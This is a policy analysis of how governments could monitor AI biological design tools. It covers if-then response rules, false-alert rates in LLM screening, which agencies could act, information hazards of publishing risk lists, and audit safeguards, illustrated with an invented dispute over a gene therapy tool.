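The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) partly answers this question by recommending an "if-then" strategy, in which the US government decides in advance which developments should prompt which responses. For example, if somebody collects a certain kind of dataset, officials start watching for the capability it could make possible. If that capability appears, they watch for attempts to use it.

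The committee starts with data because biological models depend on it and good data is scarce. A large new dataset may therefore give earlier warning than a new tool. Monitoring teams would miss it if they searched only for tools, so their trend reports should cover datasets too.

If-then rules let people agree on a response without agreeing on how likely the danger is. An official who thinks a capability is decades away loses little by accepting a rule about what to do if it arrives. But the committee's example rules mostly call for monitoring or assessment, which are easy to agree on. For a rule that restricts a tool, people would still have to agree on how much risk to accept.

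The examples also show that rules need precise wording. One calls for an assessment of weapons risk if AI models "could predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus". AI has since helped researchers design new viruses that infect bacteria. Two agencies could disagree about whether this requires an assessment, depending on how they interpret "predictably" and whether they count viruses that are harmless to people.

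The illustrative rule below, which no agency has adopted, is more specific. It would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, responsible for the response.

| Part | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| If | A developer plans to release the weights of a viral vector design tool, and experts think it at least 50% likely that the tool deserves 4 or 5 out of 5 for capability |
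| Evidence | The developer's paper and at least one laboratory result, scored separately by two experts |
| Responsible body | CAISI, through a named official |
| Then | CAISI asks the developer to delay releasing the weights and arranges closer testing |
| Deadline | Contact within three working days and test results within 30 days |
| Expiry | The request lapses after 30 days unless the tests support the score, and the rule lapses after a year unless CAISI renews it |

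Suppose Courier's developers still vet every user but plan to post the weights next month. Before any outside test, experts estimate a 20% chance that Courier deserves a 4, so the rule doesn't apply. A laboratory then gets a positive result, the estimate rises to 60%, and CAISI has three working days to call.

The 50% threshold determines much of the risk tolerance. A more cautious government might choose 20% and not require a laboratory result, and CAISI would then have called before the test. A government more worried about slowing medical research might choose 80%. Writing the number down lets people debate it before a particular developer has something to lose.

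As written, the request's expiry date lets the developers release the tool if CAISI's testers are slow. If the request stayed in force until the tests were finished, an understaffed agency could hold up a harmless tool for a year. A government might sensibly set an expiry date for most tools and keep the request in force until testing is finished for the few with the highest scores.

### What if most alerts are false?

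Suppose a monitoring system screens 5,000 papers a month, of which 10 merit action. Its filter has a sensitivity (also called recall) of 90% and a specificity of 98%, meaning that it rejects 98% of the papers that don't merit action.

The filter flags 9 of the 10 important papers. It also flags 2% of the other 4,990, which is about 100. Of the roughly 109 alerts, only 9 are right, or about one in twelve. False alerts outnumber true ones because there are so many more harmless papers than important ones.

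These figures are invented but not unreasonably pessimistic. In medical reviews, otto-SR had somewhat higher sensitivity and almost the same specificity, and recognising a relevant trial is probably easier than recognising a worrying tool. If only one paper a month merited action, the same filter would raise more than 100 false alerts for every true one.

Better sensitivity would hardly reduce false alerts. A filter that caught all 10 important papers would still raise about 100 false alerts. Raising specificity from 98% to 99% would halve that number, and raising it to 99.9% would cut it to about five. But adjusting a filter to reject more harmless papers usually makes it miss more important ones.

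A second review would remove many false alerts before they reached an official. Suppose experts spend half an hour on each flagged paper, keep 90% of those that merit action, and reject 90% of the rest.

| Stage | Papers that merit action | Other papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 10 | 4,990 | 5,000 |
| After the filter | 9 | About 100 | About 109 |
| After the second review | About 8 | About 10 | About 18 |

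If a full assessment takes half a day, assessing all 109 papers would take about 55 working days a month and require nearly three full-time experts. With the second review, the quick reading takes about 7 days and the 18 full assessments take 9, so one expert could do the work in about 16 days. Nearly half the papers that reach the full assessment now merit action.

The filter alone misses 12 important papers a year, and adding the second review raises that to about 23. The second reviewers are most likely to reject papers in which the danger isn't obvious from a quick reading, and some of those could be the most important. The team could miss fewer by setting doubtful papers aside and reviewing them again a few months later, when there may be more evidence.

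Checking alerts with a second language model instead of experts would be cheaper, but if that model made the same mistakes as the first, it would let many of the false alerts through.

The team would also struggle to learn what the filter had missed. The filter rejects about 4,890 papers a month, only one of which matters, so an expert who read 500 of them at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding it. The team could test the filter much faster by adding reference cases that experts have already scored.

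The number of review stages an alert passes through should depend on the decision it will inform. For a trend report, the team can use the filter's raw results and correct the total for known errors. The team should flag a tool for closer testing only after the second review, because a wasted test costs money. An urgent alert should wait for a full assessment, except perhaps when a release is only hours away.

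### Who could receive an alert in late 2026?

In the United States, the natural first contact is CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a RAND podcast, Guerra says she built up the government's capacity at NIST to evaluate AI models for national security vulnerabilities. Outside evaluators can already reach CAISI informally. SecureBio reports in its *2025 in Review* that it briefed CAISI staff who work on biological standards and presented to a committee that advises the government on export controls.

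CAISI could study a tool and ask its developer to delay release, but it doesn't appear to have the power to stop a release. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found that no legal restrictions covered access to biological design tools. In August 2026, they were still recommending that the government empower CAISI or a similar body to set standards for testing advanced AI. They also want mandatory standards for releasing the weights of biological models.

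Funding agencies may have more influence, because many of these tools come from universities that depend on grants. An agency could require a risk assessment before a grant recipient releases a model. Rivera similarly recommends that the White House science office define a narrow class of computer-based pathogen research that would need review before funding and again before release, and add it to the policy on dual-use research of concern. Manlangit and colleagues read the existing policy as covering AI designs only once they become part of research on specified pathogens or activities. A 2025 executive order called for that policy to be revised or replaced, so the rules are unsettled.

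The hackathon team mapped 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidance documents that might apply to protein engineering tools. They found none that could compel anyone to act on an AI tool's design before somebody makes physical material from it. They also concluded that US export controls don't clearly cover model weights or general protein design software. California's law on large AI developers does create duties, but it presumably wouldn't cover most university groups that build protein tools.

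No legal experts validated the hackathon team's readings, and the map covers only one of the eight categories in the Index. The Belfer Center report supports the map's main conclusion for the United States but not for Britain.

In the United Kingdom, the government's AI Security Institute could receive alerts. It already evaluates whether frontier language models could help people make biological weapons, so it has relevant experts. The new AI Biosecurity Lab might also receive alerts, although its announced tasks don't include assessing tools. The four British documents on the hackathon map are strategies or voluntary codes, which suggests that officials could persuade a developer to withhold a specialised tool, or attach conditions to public funding, but could not order the developer to withhold it.

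The European Union has stronger powers, but they apply mainly to other kinds of AI. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a scientific panel can send formal alerts about general-purpose models to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can then evaluate a model and ask its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A tool that only designs proteins probably isn't general-purpose under the Act, and Halstead thought that biological tools would also fall outside the Act's list of high-risk systems. The Act also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. A large model that handles many biological tasks might be a harder case for regulators or courts to decide.

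An alert may also need to reach more than one body. Rivera notes that several US agencies share responsibility for biosecurity, and suggests an interagency task force or a new central agency. Until either exists, a monitoring team would need to agree in advance who receives each kind of alert and who must reply. Otherwise, each agency might assume that another had contacted the developer.

### What can governments do once a tool has spread?

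If monitoring shows that thousands of people already have a capable tool, vetting new users won't achieve much, and governments have to rely on later obstacles to misuse. Someone with a harmful design still needs physical material, and many laboratories order synthetic DNA from companies that can check both the order and the customer.

The nine measures in RAND's August 2026 strategy fit this sequence. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, so a high score for an unreleased tool could trigger them. If a tool had already spread widely, attention would shift to the other six. One of these expands the screening of orders and customers, two detect misuse and share warning signs, and three aim to deter attacks by providing early warning, tracing attacks to their source and responding quickly to outbreaks.

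Screening has large gaps. In *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) describe it as central to biosecurity policy in the US, the EU, the UK and New Zealand, but say that many providers elsewhere have no explicit duty to screen. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that even US providers can choose whether to screen. A Senate bill introduced in February 2026, S.3741, would make screening mandatory. NTI reports the criticism that the bill relies on comparing orders with known sequences, which might miss a harmful sequence that AI had designed to be new. Screening sequences by their likely function could help, but still needs research.

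Knowing which tools are spreading could help screeners decide what to prepare for. If protein design tools that produce unfamiliar sequences were spreading quickly, screening companies would have more reason to invest in predicting what those sequences do. That investment would be less urgent if the tools spreading were mostly ones that plan experiments.

Governments should base the decision to strengthen screening on trend reports that show a capability approaching, well before anyone can confirm that it has spread. A developer can post a tool's weights in an afternoon, whereas RAND cautions that some safeguards will take years to build and test. It also cautions that several safeguards will work poorly if the US acts alone.

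## What should be published, and who should check the system?

If a government body asks a developer to delay a release because of a score, the developer will want to know what the score is based on. So will any scientist who suspects that the assessors misread a paper. To check the score, they need the tool's name, the rubric and the evidence. But a published list of named tools, ranked by risk score, would also help someone looking for a dangerous tool.

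### Could a list of risky tools help an attacker?

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center, uses the narrower term "information hazard of concern" for information that somebody could use, with little or no modification, to cause serious, widespread harm. A ranked list of tools might come close to that definition because it would save an attacker the work of sorting them. The assessors behind the Global Risk Index narrowed 1,131 tools to 13 Red ones, and a novice who couldn't make that selection could still read the resulting list in a minute.

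The working paper cites al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who started an anthrax weapons programme after studying Western biomedical publications. His group set up a rudimentary laboratory but never carried out a large-scale anthrax attack. Published detail can evidently attract and guide people with bad intentions. However, those publications described laboratory methods, so the case is weaker evidence about the risk of publishing a list of software.

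The drawbacks of secrecy are easier to document. Because the Index doesn't name the tools it scored, Manlangit and colleagues had to base their map of laws on a list from Epoch AI's data, which they describe as a proxy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two figures that match the Index's, but its readers can't check whether the high-concern tools are still open or whether the assessors classified them correctly.

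Even the size of the original list is uncertain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis of 1,107 tools from 76 countries, while Zakaria gives 1,131 tools, also from 76 countries. These are probably two versions of one list, but the difference of 24 tools has no obvious public explanation. The review also reports that the analysis found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. If that is right, developers don't release the worrying tools any more freely than the others, which would be important for policy. But outsiders can't rerun the calculation without the scores.

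When a team publishes its data, other people find mistakes. Manlangit's team noticed the gaps in Epoch's database because they could search it. Readers can likewise check the table of agreement values in Sharma and colleagues and find that one total doesn't match the values.

Secret scores can also harm developers unfairly. If an official privately warns a funder that a tool is rated Red, its developers may lose a grant without learning that anyone had scored their work. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people could use screening tools like theirs for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research, and they stress that a flag doesn't mean a paper's authors were negligent.

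Secrecy gives less protection when the list is easy to reproduce. Epoch AI already publishes the names of 1,196 models. At the price per abstract that Tran's team paid for screening, a language model could read 1,196 abstracts for about 60 cents. Scoring them against a rubric would cost more, but not enough to stop anyone. Withholding a list that a machine made from public abstracts therefore achieves little. Experts' judgements are most worth restricting because they are harder to copy, especially judgements about which claimed capabilities are real and which stage of an attack a tool would help with.

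### What do existing projects publish?

| Project | Public | Restricted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Risk Index | Method, categories and totals | Names of the 57 finalists | Manlangit and colleagues infer an information hazard |
| Epoch AI's database | 1,196 named models, search terms and prompts | Safeguard data, available on request | None given in its report |
| RIO, as RAND plans it | Summaries and charts | Detailed dashboards and assessments, for trusted governments | None given on the project page |
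| Manlangit and colleagues' dashboard | Code and a map of laws | Files that link tools to risks | To limit information hazards |
| Sharma and colleagues' study | Prompts, rubrics and scored preprints | Nothing mentioned | To let others check the work |

Manlangit and colleagues "interpret" the missing names in the Index as a deliberate precaution and follow the same practice, but they quote no statement from the Index confirming this. Their paper does name several well-known protein tools when it discusses gaps in Epoch's data, which seems harmless because it attaches no risk scores to them.

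Epoch AI's redaction hides less than it might seem to. Safeguards are rare outside frontier language models, and 98.6% of specialised models have none. The redaction mostly hides which few models do have safeguards, and what kind. There may be a good reason for that, since a list of open models whose developers had left dangerous data out of training would show an attacker which ones to fine-tune.

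The redaction also makes errors harder for developers to notice. Epoch AI prompts the language model to count only concrete actions as safeguards. It doesn't count developers' statements that they believe the benefits of release outweigh the risks, or that they consulted someone about biosecurity. The rule is sensible, but some developers who think they took precautions will disagree with the result, and they have to request access to see it. Epoch offers the data to researchers and others with a "legitimate interest" but doesn't explain how it decides who has one.

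RAND doesn't say on its project page which governments it would trust with RIO's details. It also doesn't mention access for auditors, independent researchers, or developers who want to see their own tool's assessment. RIO would probably score some tools whose developers live in countries without access. RAND may settle these questions before launch.

Sharma and colleagues made the opposite choice and published their scored dataset. It is in effect a ranked list of sensitive papers, but the abstracts were already public, and the ranking is a rather unreliable guide for an attacker because experts haven't validated the scores. A validated ranking would be more useful to everyone, including attackers, so the case for publishing it in full would be weaker.

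### What can be borrowed from other fields?

Security researchers who find a software flaw often follow a custom called coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's maker privately, allow a fixed period for a repair (commonly 90 days), and then publish. This protects users because the maker can send them the repair. A monitoring team could similarly contact a developer before a tool's release, while the developer can still change the tool. Once the weights are public, contacting the developer first is useful mainly because they may spot a mistake in the score.

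DNA screening is closer to the software case, since screening companies can update their own programs. *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025), a newsletter on catastrophic biological risks, includes a report from IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit that works on biosecurity standards. IBBIS co-wrote a study which found that screening software could detect AI-designed proteins but needed patching. According to IBBIS, the study also led to the first formal endorsement by a leading journal of tiered access to hazardous data, in which people see different amounts of detail depending on who they are and why they need it. This is a single case, and IBBIS was involved in it, but it suggests that a respected journal will publish a finding even when some of the evidence is restricted.

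Managed access is older in genetics, where databases such as dbGaP show sensitive genomic data only to authenticated researchers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that journals could do the same with detailed methods while keeping abstracts open. A monitoring team could adapt NTI's managed-access framework to its records. Anyone could read the rubric, totals and error rates. Approved researchers could also see the names and scores of tools in the category they study. Only auditors and a few officials could read the notes on how someone might misuse a tool.

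The Meselson Center's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* describes a procedure that could serve as a model for deciding what belongs in each tier. Researchers assess the hazard before they submit a proposal and again within eight weeks of starting, then repeat both assessments at the end. They rate probability and impact on five-point scales and look up the result in a matrix. Most projects should pass quickly, but a risky one may have to leave out methods or data, and in rare cases the organisation may stop it. An independent review body checks the decisions.

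Parts of this procedure would need to change for a monitoring system. The matrix can rank risks in the wrong order, as risk matrices often do. Monitoring has no natural end, so the review would have to happen before each public release of data. The procedure also relies heavily on self-regulation, which can fall short, according to the working paper itself.

### Nine safeguards and what they cost

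The safeguards below are a proposal. Some projects already use parts of it, but none appears to use all of it.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A public rubric with version numbers | Assessors change the standard without anyone noticing | Developers can tailor their papers to it, and the top scores may need vague wording |
| A log of models, prompts and score changes | A change of LLM judge looks like a change in risk | Staff must keep a second version without tool names |
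| A source passage for each score | The judge invents or misreads evidence | Someone has to check the passages, which can also identify a tool |
| Published error rates and coverage gaps | Readers trust the totals too much | Experts must score samples, and developers learn where nobody is looking |
| A named person responsible for each score | Everyone blames the software for a mistake | That person may face pressure or harassment |
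| A developer's right to reply and correct | Mistakes last for years | Staff must answer complaints, including weak ones |
| Disclosure of funding and conflicts | Hidden interests influence the scores | Some experts may decline to take part |
| Independent audit with access to restricted data | The team is the only judge of its own work | Expert time, and one more place from which data could leak |
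| Security for the database | Someone steals the list | Legitimate users work more slowly |

Epoch AI comes fairly close on the first three. It publishes its prompts and labels each entry with the amount of human review it received. But its published list of database columns has no column for the language model's supporting quotations, though the notes columns may contain some of them. A monitoring team could include such quotations in the restricted version and give the public only the type of source, such as "developer's paper" or "independent test".

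Publishing error rates helps policymakers judge how far to trust a total count of tools. For example, a team could state that "our search finds about 75% of tools, and fewer of those without a paper." Publishing such figures is uncomfortable for the team because its critics will quote them. The team could publish the overall figure and share details of the worst gaps only with the auditor, so that developers who want to avoid attention learn less from the publication.

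Naming a responsible person can backfire if it gives that person a reason to hide mistakes. The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* describes a proposal by Snyder and colleagues for a "just culture" in the oversight of risky research. Under this proposal, an independent authority would help researchers with difficult cases and respond to violations in graduated steps, and people could report incidents without being punished. A monitoring team could have a similar rule against punishing people who report their own scoring errors. Harassment of the named person is harder to deal with, but the team could show the public only a job title and give the name to developers, auditors and officials.

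Disclosure of interests matters because the field is small. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund, commissioned Epoch AI's database and also paid for Carter and Butchello's framework for restricting access to tools. In the newsletter from Tessa and Anemone, Sentinel lists safeguards for biological AI models among its priorities. Epoch's finding that few models have safeguards therefore supports the case for Sentinel's programme. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who together produced the Index, gave Epoch its first keywords, and Epoch adapted their categories. Carter and Butchello thank a Dr Toby Webster, presumably the Index's lead author, for comments.

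These connections mean that the Index and Epoch's database are not independent checks on each other. If the same kind of tool is missing from both, shared categories and keywords could be the reason. The organisations disclosed the connections themselves, and none of this suggests that anybody behaved badly.

An auditor should therefore come from outside this group, and the monitoring team should not be able to dismiss them. Whoever funds the auditor could threaten to withdraw the money, so a fixed term of several years, with the funding set aside at the start, would help. The auditor would also need to know enough biology to challenge the team, which rules out most ordinary auditing firms. IBBIS's portal for testing DNA screening software is a partial precedent. It uses a standard test set from the US standards agency NIST, and according to Tessa and Anemone's newsletter, IBBIS invites screening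 companies and software developers to sign up for evaluation. However, the portal is voluntary, and it tests software against known answers, which don't exist for risk scores.

An audit can be useful without covering every tool. If two experts each rescored the same 50 randomly chosen tools at half a day per tool, the work would take 50 person-days. If they found no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6% (the upper 95% confidence limit). The auditor could publish how many scores were checked and how many had serious disagreements, without naming any tools. The auditor should also check a few tools that triage rejected, because errors there never lead to a complaint.

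The first security step is to store less, so the team shouldn't write a detailed account of how someone could misuse a tool unless it needs one. It could also keep names and scores in separate files, record who opens each entry, and prevent users from downloading the whole list at once. Each of these steps slows legitimate work. For example, an official who wanted to compare 200 tools might have to ask the team to run the comparison.

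### A disputed score, from complaint to correction

In this invented case, a monitoring service has given the gene therapy tool Courier an Amber rating, with a capability score of 3 out of 5. Anyone can download Courier's weights. On 1 March, the service's LLM judge reads a paper from a second university reporting designs that reach an organ Courier's developers never tested. The judge raises the capability score to 4. A busy expert approves the change, and Courier's rating becomes Red.

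The service writes to Courier's developers the same day. Before it shows them the entry, it asks them to confirm who they are by making a small change to Courier's official download page, which an impostor could not do. They then see Courier's score, the passage it is based on, the version of the rubric and the name of the scientist responsible.

A week later, they complain that the passage describes a derived model rather than Courier itself, because the second university had fine-tuned Courier on its own data. They also argue that their paper's section on responsible use should lower Courier's score.

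Two experts who had no part in the original decision review the complaint. The second university's methods section confirms the first point, so the experts return Courier to 3 and Amber and correct its history back to 1 March. They reject the second point because the section on responsible use states good intentions but doesn't limit what a user can do. The derived model gets its own entry, with a provisional 4 and a Red rating, and the service writes to the second university.

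| Who | What they see during the dispute | What they see afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The number of open disputes, updated each quarter | One correction in the log, labelled "evidence concerned a different model" |
| Courier's developers | Their score, the passage, the rubric version and the responsible scientist's name | The decision on both points, with reasons |
| Auditor | The same, plus the judge's prompt and raw answers and the first expert's notes | The full record, including who received the correction |
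| Government | Courier as Red, marked "disputed" | Courier as Amber, the derived model as Red, and an explanation |

The public sees only quarterly figures because daily ones could reveal Courier's rating. Anyone who had read the second university's paper might notice the number of Red viral vector tools rise by one that week and guess why. Quarterly totals make this harder, but the public also learns about real changes later. In this case, the quarterly total of Red tools would include one more viral vector tool than before. The mistaken total also included one more, but it was a different tool.

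Officials who saw the wrong rating need the correction too. The service can write to everyone who opened Courier's entry after 1 March, because its access records list them. Anyone who passed the rating on to a funder would have to forward the correction, and the service can't be sure they will.

The review needs a deadline. The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* attributes the small amount of biosecurity research that goes through existing US review to slow and opaque procedures. The service might give itself 20 working days and hand the case to the auditor if it missed the deadline. Automatically cancelling a disputed score would encourage developers to complain about every high score, although it would be simpler. Courier's developers could also ask the auditor to reconsider the point they lost.

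The auditor would then check whether the service had made the same mistake elsewhere, because a language model could easily credit one tool with another's results. Epoch AI's database has 253 fine-tuned models. Checking that many at 15 minutes each would take one person about eight working days.
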